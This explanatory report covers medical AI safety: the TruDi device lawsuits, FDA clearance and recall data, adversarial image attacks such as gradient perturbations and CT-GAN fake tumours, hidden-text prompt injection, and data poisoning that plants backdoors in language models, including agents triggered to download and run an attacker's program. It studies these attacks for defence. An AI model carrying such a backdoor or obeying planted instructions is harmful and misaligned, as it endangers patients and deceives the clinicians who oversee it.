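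Fernihough's suit also claims that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. It says Dean had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Federal payment records show that Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Dean's lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it.

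The two strokes are weaker evidence about the AI than two unrelated cases would be, because the same surgeon performed both operations, using the same product. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) lists the possible explanations Ralph's lawyers considered before she sued: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, and a defect in the device, particularly in its use of AI. Her lawyer said Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A representative of the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly.

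That 2024 opinion came from a dispute over what Ralph could find out before suing. A trial court had ordered Acclarent to provide testimony and documents about TruDi, including its AI. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier and addressing whether the FDA had approved its inclusion, but Ralph's lawyer argued that only live testimony would ensure complete and accurate answers. The appeals court overturned the order because Ralph had not shown why she needed the testimony at that stage. It did not rule on whether TruDi was defective.

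The dispute is partly about explainability. Almost two years after the operation, Ralph's lawyers were still trying to learn who had built the AI and who had checked that it identified anatomy reliably. Bishop asks in *AI Litigation Update* how courts will divide liability among the supplier of an AI component, the manufacturer that adopts it and the doctor who relies on it.

Both suits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, added an entry on Ralph's case, *Incident 1436* (2026), in March 2026. Neither that entry nor the one on Donna Fernihough's case records an outcome.

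### How a device reaches patients without a trial

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require a prospective test on patients. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Substantial equivalence means that the new device has the same intended use and is similar enough in technology and performance to raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

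For example, the company applied for clearance of TruDi's third version on 23 June 2023, using the second version as the predicate, and the FDA cleared it four weeks later. Engineers had compared the system's position readings with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software and electrical safety, and rehearsed matching a scan and navigating an instrument. The summary republished by Innolitics says that "Clinical data was not necessary". It lists manual editing of anatomical segments and a 3D view of the path to a target among the software changes, but does not mention machine learning. It reports how accurately the system located instruments, but not how accurately the software identified anatomy.

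These tests are suited to finding a fault in the magnetic tracking. They are much less suited to checking whether an algorithm can recognise a carotid artery in a patient with unusual anatomy. For that, researchers would need scans from many patients and an expert's labels to compare with the software's. They could use scans that hospitals already hold, so they would not need to perform experimental surgery.

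The predicate can also be older than the AI. The 2023 recall lists the faulty software under a clearance the FDA issued in January 2020, well before Acclarent announced the machine-learning feature, so that clearance is not evidence that the agency reviewed the feature. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers often satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices with no AI, and that the traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective.

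Clearance by likeness is defensible because requiring a patient trial for every software change would delay repairs, including the one that corrected the curette display. The case is much weaker when a company adds a function that the predicate device never had. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, says the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

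The FDA may now have less capacity to apply them. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main testing unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. These scientists had tried to "break" the models in devices by testing them in varied clinical situations. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The department says the FDA is still recruiting.

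### Recalls and reports across all AI devices

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had reached 1,357 by February 2026, twice the number authorised through 2022, and the agency says the list is incomplete. The best-known study of their recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Its researchers, from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, matched all FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so one device could have several events.

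The letter linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. According to Reuters, it put this at about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

The 43% is a share of recalls, not the chance that an AI device will be recalled in its first year. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8%, and that half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation.

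The comparison with other devices can also mislead. AI devices are newer on average, and a device that has been on sale for only two years can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. Unless the comparison allows for age, a larger share of AI devices' recalls will seem to come early. The comparison group also includes products with no software, which never need a software correction. Many recalls are software corrections, including the TruDi recall, in which customers kept the system and installed a new version.

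The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is more useful for policy. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Of the 903 devices studied, manufacturers later recalled 43, and they had reported clinical studies for only 13 of those. Few devices had been formally withdrawn from the market. A missing study may not itself cause a recall, since a company that skips clinical testing may also be careless in other ways. But the association gives hospitals a reason to ask for clinical results before they buy.

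Incident reports about AI devices in general are hard to interpret for the same reasons as those about TruDi. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others could involve a broken cable or an injury unrelated to the device, but a brief report may also omit a software fault that did occur.

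According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display, and had told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". The company was judging its own product and declined to explain every incident fully. Even so, the 16 reports cannot be treated as 16 failures of the algorithm. A confusing display can also cause a doctor to miss an abnormal rhythm, so faults outside the AI matter for safety too.

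Another report, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabelling fetal body parts. It did not allege that any patient had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the software, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

### Attempts to collect better evidence

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates patient safety, opened its existing problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. The network accepts reports of near misses as well as errors, and covers AI tools used in patient care, not only AI-enabled medical devices (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). According to an ECRI survey, hospitals most often encountered ambient scribes, which draft medical notes from a recorded conversation.

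The survey asked 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance about the past year. Of these, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures don't measure how often errors occur, because a leader who knew of one bad output counts the same as one who knew of hundreds. The large share who were unsure suggests that a reporting network will miss many errors because nobody recognises them.

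To measure how often a device fails, hospitals have to track its ordinary use as well as its failures. In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the organisation had an FDA contract to help develop a way of doing this for AI devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. If the project records how many times clinicians use each device and which software version it runs, it could supply the figures missing from the TruDi dispute.

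Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before installing an AI tool, who has the authority to intervene when it fails. Someone must be able to override it during a procedure, suspend it across a department and decide when it is safe to use again. The TruDi recall required such decisions, because hospitals had to keep the affected curettes out of use until the corrected software was installed.

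## Medical images altered to mislead diagnostic models

Adversarial examples, such as subtly altered scans, can mislead AI models that read medical images. Researchers have demonstrated this many times in tests since 2018. In 2019, the Harvard and MIT researchers who warned of the problem in the journal *Science* knew of no such attack in health care, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. The later studies described here are also experiments, not investigations of real incidents.

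### How small changes add up

When developers train an image model, their software calculates the gradient of the model's error. The gradient shows how the error would rise or fall if each of the model's internal weights changed slightly, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels of an image and change each pixel in the direction that increases the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, introduced the simplest version:

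*x′* = *x* + *e* · sign(gradient)

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one and *e* is the most that any pixel may change. The sign is +1 or −1, so the attacker uses only the direction of the gradient and changes each pixel by *e*.

Suppose a model reads an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, adds the results and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. A patient with a tumour has an image with brightnesses of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5:

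(2 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.5) = 0.1

The model correctly reports a tumour. To cause an error, the attacker has to lower the score, which means darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. If *e* is 0.02, the brightnesses become 0.58, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.52:

(2 × 0.58) − (1 × 0.52) + (1 × 0.38) − (2 × 0.52) = −0.02

The model now misses the tumour, although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of the full range.

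The attack worked on four pixels only because the score was already close to zero. With more pixels, an attacker can overturn a confident answer. If an image has 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the change to each pixel shifts the score by 0.0002, but together the changes shift it by about 10. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by about 0.04, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore classify a grainy scan correctly and still fail on one that an attacker has altered.

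Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like simple sums for small changes to build up in the same way. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and, if a pixel's total change exceeds *e*, reduces that change to *e*.

### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the gradient exactly requires a copy of the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested how much an attacker could do without one. They built three models, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They attacked each model with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a cap of 0.02. To imitate an attacker without the model, they calculated the changes on a separately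 trained substitute and gave the altered images to the target model.

| Accuracy | Unaltered images | Attacker has the model | Attacker has a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Each model chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Under attack, the models did worse because the attacks pushed every image towards the wrong answer. Their average confidence stayed above 90%, so a hospital that double-checked only the uncertain cases would have caught few of these errors.

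The substitutes had the same architecture as their targets, which made the attack easier. But as Finlayson and colleagues point out, developers build most medical image models by adapting one of a few standard networks, so an attacker could often guess the right one. Products could also fail together, since an altered image that fools one may fool others with a similar design.

Attackers who can only submit images and read the output can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the image slightly and recording how the scores change. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that this is feasible against models that answer questions about medical images, provided the attacker can see the scores the model gives to possible next words. A product that shows only its final answer would block this version of the attack, but hiding the scores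 does not protect models that anyone can download. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked Google's MedGemma with full access to the model, using images of 18 confirmed cancers.

### Why someone would alter a scan

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the best-known argument about motive in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (*Science*, 2019), and they were most concerned about fraud. Samuel Finlayson dismissed the idea of a doctor falsifying cancer diagnoses to hurt people, telling Axios that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). Billing fraud has a more ordinary motive, and some doctors and hospitals already charge for more expensive procedures than they performed. The article therefore examines the insurance industry's interests and controls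 as well as technical defences (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes how such a fraud might work. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to prevent unnecessary procedures by requiring a model to confirm from a photograph that each patient needs surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs, choosing borderline cases in which a human reviewer would struggle to prove the model wrong. An insurer could also alter images to hide mild eye disease and avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company could alter them to make tumours appear to shrink during a trial.

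These scenarios are plausible because the person cheating already handles the images and does not need to hack anything. But they depend on insurers or regulators letting a model's output determine a payment or an approval, which the researchers predicted but had not observed.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

A doctor who looks at the scan can often catch a gradient attack, because the disease is still visible. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that this safeguard fails when the attacker changes the anatomy in the scan. The software cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. One network, trained on lung nodules 10 to 16 mm across, adds a tumour. Another, trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm, replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds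 noise to match the scan's grain and pastes the cube back. Training each network took 26 hours on a single graphics card, using scans from a free public collection.

Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the software had removed tumours. The 81 missed cancers are 90% of those readings, but the paper's text gives 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. The radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of unaltered scans, so their errors on the altered scans were not due to a lack of skill. A prize-winning cancer detection model found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

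The radiologists agreed that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers told them about the attack and showed them 20 more scans, they still accepted 60% to 70% of the added tumours as real and missed about 90% of the removals. Those figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also began to call some real tumours fake, so a general warning to staff could cause new errors.

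A much cruder method failed. When the researchers simply pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified every fake.

### AI reports that omit or invent a finding

Some newer models write full radiology reports. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two such models for chest CT scans by altering both the scan and the text prompt that accompanies it. The attack made the models leave out high-risk findings, such as nodules, or report findings that were not there.

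Either error could injure a patient. An invented nodule might lead to a needless biopsy, though the doctor planning it would normally look at the scan and might notice that there was no nodule. An omission is harder to catch because nobody has a reason to recheck a scan that was reported as normal. The danger is greatest when a radiologist reads the draft report first and checks the scan only quickly, which is when automation bias is most likely.

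The attacker must control the prompt as well as the image. A hospital product may generate its own prompt, which whoever supplies the scan cannot change, so the result is more relevant to an intruder with access to the software than to a clinic that submits false images.

*CoRPA* (2025) starts with a clinical mistake, such as a missed feature on a chest X-ray, and generates a false report and image to match, without any knowledge of the target model. It takes this approach because ordinary pixel attacks may not resemble the errors doctors make. Researchers have tested few report-writing models with either kind of attack, and the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* still calls such security testing "an emerging challenge".

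### Models trained jointly by several hospitals

Hospitals that cannot share patient records can still train a model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals doing this with CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text. The simulated hospitals left CLIP's image-reading part unchanged and trained only a final layer to classify small benchmark images of organs, colon tissue and kidney cells. The simulated attacker had broken into one hospital and could see the whole model.

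The table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent when the server simply averages the hospitals' weights.

| Accuracy | Unaltered images | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.03 | *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | 90.1% | 77.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Colon tissue | 84.7% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The results for the smallest change, 0.01, matter most because that change was invisible in all three kinds of image, by the researchers' measure of visual similarity. A change of 0.05 was visible in all of them. The 0.01 change still more than halved accuracy on colon tissue. The researchers also tried three other ways of combining the hospitals' work, and with each of them the same change reduced accuracy on the organ images to below 6%.

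Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is. A doctor would immediately notice if software called a lung a liver. Mistaking a tumour for healthy colon tissue is far more dangerous, because the error is believable and could delay treatment.

Every hospital holds a copy of the same model, so an attacker who breaks into the least protected hospital can use its copy to prepare altered images for all the others. *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026), a statement from the researchers' university, warns that an attack on one hospital could spread to the others through the shared model. That would require tampering with the model's training, as in data poisoning. The image attacks in the table do not demonstrate this kind of spread, because they leave the model unchanged.

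The study also doesn't show that joint training makes a model easier to fool, because it didn't include a model trained in one place for comparison. The unchanged CLIP component may be part of the problem. When Fime and colleagues retrained the entire network on the organ images, three of the four joint methods kept 89% to 96% accuracy against the invisible change, but simple averaging kept only about 5%. Full retraining took about four times as long, and the researchers warn that it tends to make the model less useful for other tasks.

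### Could it happen in a working hospital?

To alter a scan, an outsider has to intercept it after the machine produces it and before anyone reads it. Mirsky and colleagues tested this at a hospital that had given permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to install a hidden computer between a CT scanner and the hospital's image archive. They could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the network had sent without effective encryption, and within ten minutes had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was not common practice. The test covered only one hospital, in 2019, but the weakness came from ordinary habits and old equipment, which hospitals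 are slow to replace.

The changes must also survive any processing of the image before the model reads it. Resizing and lossy compression discard fine detail and could remove part of a pixel-by-pixel change, so the laboratory results may overstate how well such attacks would work in a hospital. But hospitals usually do not compress scans, according to Mirsky and colleagues, and an attacker can choose smoother changes that are more likely to survive.

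An attacker could also attach a patch to the camera lens. Finlayson and colleagues designed a visible patch that works on any image. It cut the target model's accuracy to below 10% in all three tasks, even when they designed it using a substitute model. Anyone who looked at the image would see the patch, so this method is suited to attacking systems that approve claims without human review.

Most criminals have easier options than altering medical images to mislead a diagnostic model. A dishonest clinic can bill for a procedure it never performed, and an intruder who controls the hospital's network can demand a ransom. Even someone who wants to mislead a model may not need to use its gradients to work out how to alter an image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports that faint text hidden in medical images led four commercial models to give harmful answers,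 and that the attack required no access to the models' inner workings.

Submitting another patient's scan is also simpler than altering one, but easier to detect. X-rays and retinal images can identify people almost as reliably as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. An altered image would pass that check because it still comes from the right patient. Gradient attacks are therefore most useful to a fraudster where software both approves the claim and checks the patient's identity.

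The lack of known cases in 2019 is only partly reassuring, because a successful attack leaves an image that looks normal. The hospital would need a trusted copy of the original to prove that anyone had changed it.

### Defences and their cost

The most common way to protect a model against altered images is adversarial training, in which developers add such images, correctly labeled, to the training data. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary images (Finlayson and colleagues, 2018). *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) states that in models that answer questions about medical images, adversarial training also often weakens performance on new cases and the quality of the clinical reasoning. The paper proposes a different training method meant to avoid this.

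Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that adversarial training lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary scans and raises it by 60 points on altered ones. It prevents more errors than it causes only if attackers have altered more than about 3% of the scans. That rate would be extraordinary among a hospital's own patients. An insurer that pays claims based on a model's output might have more reason to accept lower accuracy on ordinary scans, because people attempting fraud would target its system.

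Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size can overturn the model's answer. The model classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) explain in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* that this works only if the model stays accurate on noisy images. This is hard in medicine, where noise can hide a small lesion.

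Other defences try to clean each image, or the model's internal representation of it, at the time of use. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector of altered scans with a cleaning step for jointly trained models that look for brain tumours. Fime and colleagues tested two such defences and got mixed results, though they concluded that both helped. Against the invisible change, with simple averaging, one defence reduced accuracy on organ images from 77% to 21%. It raised accuracy on kidney cells from 4% to 32%, but the figure was exactly 32.07% for every attack at every strength, which suggests that the model was giving nearly every image the same label. The other defence changed accuracy by less than 4 points on all three kinds of image. The two defences made the model about 1.2 and 1.8 times slower. Fime and colleagues do not report how either one affects accuracy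 on unaltered scans, which make up nearly all of a hospital's work.

Digital signatures can protect image files without reducing a model's accuracy. The scanner signs each scan, and any later change, however small, makes the signature invalid. The standard file format for medical images already has a place for signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them. The software that displays the scan, and any model that reads it, would also have to check the signature. Signing would stop both the gradient attack and the false tumours if the attacker altered the file after the scan, but it would not reveal a patch stuck to the lens beforehand.

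## Medical models trained on poisoned data

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so the fault reaches everyone who uses the model, whereas an altered scan misleads it about one patient. The attacker doesn't need access to any hospital that runs the model. In the best-known medical example, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in the text used to train language models. The attack was simulated, and the later work described here also consists of experiments and hypothetical scenarios.

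### One part in 100,000

Researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service. NYU Langone, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

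Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. About 600 false web pages of 1,680 tokens each would make up that share.

An attacker can easily write 600 pages with a chatbot's help, but getting them into the training data is harder. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, or 270 times the share in Alber's experiment.

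Web text also contains medical falsehoods that nobody planted to mislead a model. A developer who finds a false claim in the training text may be unable to tell whether a sincere believer or an attacker wrote it, and therefore whether the resulting bad advice is a safety failure or a security failure.

The experiment measured harmful answers but did not measure harm to patients. Carew, a physician who reviewed it, said that using a single training dataset was a significant limitation. He still uses medical AI tools to supplement traditional databases, but reads their answers critically.

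### Why benchmarks missed the false advice

The poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on how hospitals should oversee language models. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many subjects. If five of a test's 1,000 questions are on the poisoned topic, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way for a score of 80%. Multiple-choice questions also don't test the free-text advice a model would give a patient.

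Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The software can flag any answer that includes a link missing from the database. The check could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press report on the study.

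Because this check examines answers, it can catch a false claim whether an attacker planted it or the model made it up. Its value in a clinic depends on how often it flags sound advice. If 1% of a model's statements were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, only one flagged statement in 12 would be harmful. The same problem produced so many false sepsis alerts. The database also needs regular updates, or the check will flag correct advice about new treatments.

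### Poisoning that waits for a trigger

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. An attacker who swaps the labels on thousands of chest X-rays would produce a model that often confuses healthy and diseased lungs, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the problem. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains in a survey of such attacks. The trigger might be a small mark in the corner of an X-ray that makes the model report healthy lungs. The model performs normally on images without the mark, so testing won't reveal the backdoor unless the test set includes marked images.

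Alber's attack falls between these two types. It targeted medical topics and left benchmark scores largely intact, but it needed no secret trigger, so a patient could receive the false advice just by asking about one of those topics.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners reported that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changed with the size of the model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text to make it produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

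The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The larger models were trained on much more clean text, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. The shares below are calculated using the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

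| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. If so, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the smaller share of poisoned data because they can learn from fewer examples. The choice of trigger probably matters too. This trigger rarely if ever appears in ordinary text, so adding clean text does little to teach the model that normal sentences can follow it.

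Medical misinformation is different because a false claim about a vaccine competes with every accurate page about that vaccine, and a larger training set has more of those pages. The fixed-number result may not apply to an attack like Alber's for this reason. It did not hold for the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject. That attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

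The fixed-number pattern did hold when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. They planted a backdoor that made two models comply with harmful requests. For one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This matters to hospitals because developers often build medical models by fine-tuning general ones.

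### From gibberish to harmful actions

A doctor would notice gibberish immediately. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that access to training data has been the main limit on attackers, since someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page was included could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened.

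Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data and whether it can cause more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

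In one version, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's ordinary request. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted an attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in text the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models had almost identical benchmark scores.

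This work shows that a backdoor can survive clean training and lead to a harmful action. It does not retest the fixed-number rule, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text. The results suggest that implanting such behaviour takes more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study.

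A similar attack on a hospital agent might use a drug's name as the trigger, since the name would appear in patient records without the attacker putting it there. Hu and colleagues did not test medical tasks, and their largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones.

### Forty-one studies and eight imagined attacks

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) applies this research to hospitals. It reviews 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model regardless of the size of its training set, typically making it misbehave on at least 60% of inputs that contain the trigger.

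These figures come from laboratory experiments, only some of which used medical data. The results for image models draw on standard collections of everyday photographs as well as some medical images. A few hundred samples can be enough for some backdoors, but not necessarily for every medical model. One hundred documents were not enough in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, and the attack by Draganov and colleagues depended on the share of poisoned data.

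The article then constructs eight attacks on health care systems. It gives a confidence rating for each and estimates how long routine monitoring would take to detect the attack.

| Hypothetical attack | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector misses cases in one demographic group | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Decision-support model favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
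| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Jointly trained pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients plant false histories in medical records | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation model favours certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage model gives some groups lower priority | More than 1 year | Low |
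| Supplier's poisoned model reaches 50–200 institutions | More than 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi reserves high confidence for scenarios that health care studies directly support, and gives that rating to none of the eight. The detection times are expert judgements rather than measurements from real attacks, though they may help a hospital plan.

The scenarios also vary in how practical they are. A technician who already contributes images to a training set could add 250 altered ones during ordinary work. The fake-patient attack would require 200 to 500 people to recite scripted medical histories at appointments over 12 to 18 months, any of whom could expose the plan. Many attackers would have simpler options, such as prompt injection. For systems that look up documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* judges that prompt injection is often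 a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### How scattered records hide a pattern

A backdoor that affects a small group of patients may be almost invisible at any one hospital. Suppose a model normally detects 90% of pneumonia cases, but only 30% in a group that makes up 1% of pneumonia patients. Its overall detection rate falls to 89.4%. A hospital with 500 pneumonia cases a year would miss about three additional cases, which could easily be chance. Fifty such hospitals would miss about 150, but only someone who combined their records would see the pattern. Even then, investigators might mistake it for a known inequality in medical care or for dataset shift.

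Privacy law makes combining those records harder. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows hospitals to use patient data for operations and research under conditions that can include removing identifying details, signing data-use agreements or getting approval from an ethics board. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and limits automated decisions about individuals. According to Abtahi, most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The article describes these difficulties as operational rather than legally insurmountable, so hospitals could overcome many of them by agreeing in advance how to monitor for attacks.

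The poisoned data can be just as hard to find. In one of the article's examples, 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 samples, and an insider at one of them poisons 250. The poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the combined data but 1.25% of that institution's data, so a check there would examine data with 50 times the concentration of poisoned samples. In federated learning, that institution may be the only one that can inspect those samples.

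### Screening, retraining and monitoring

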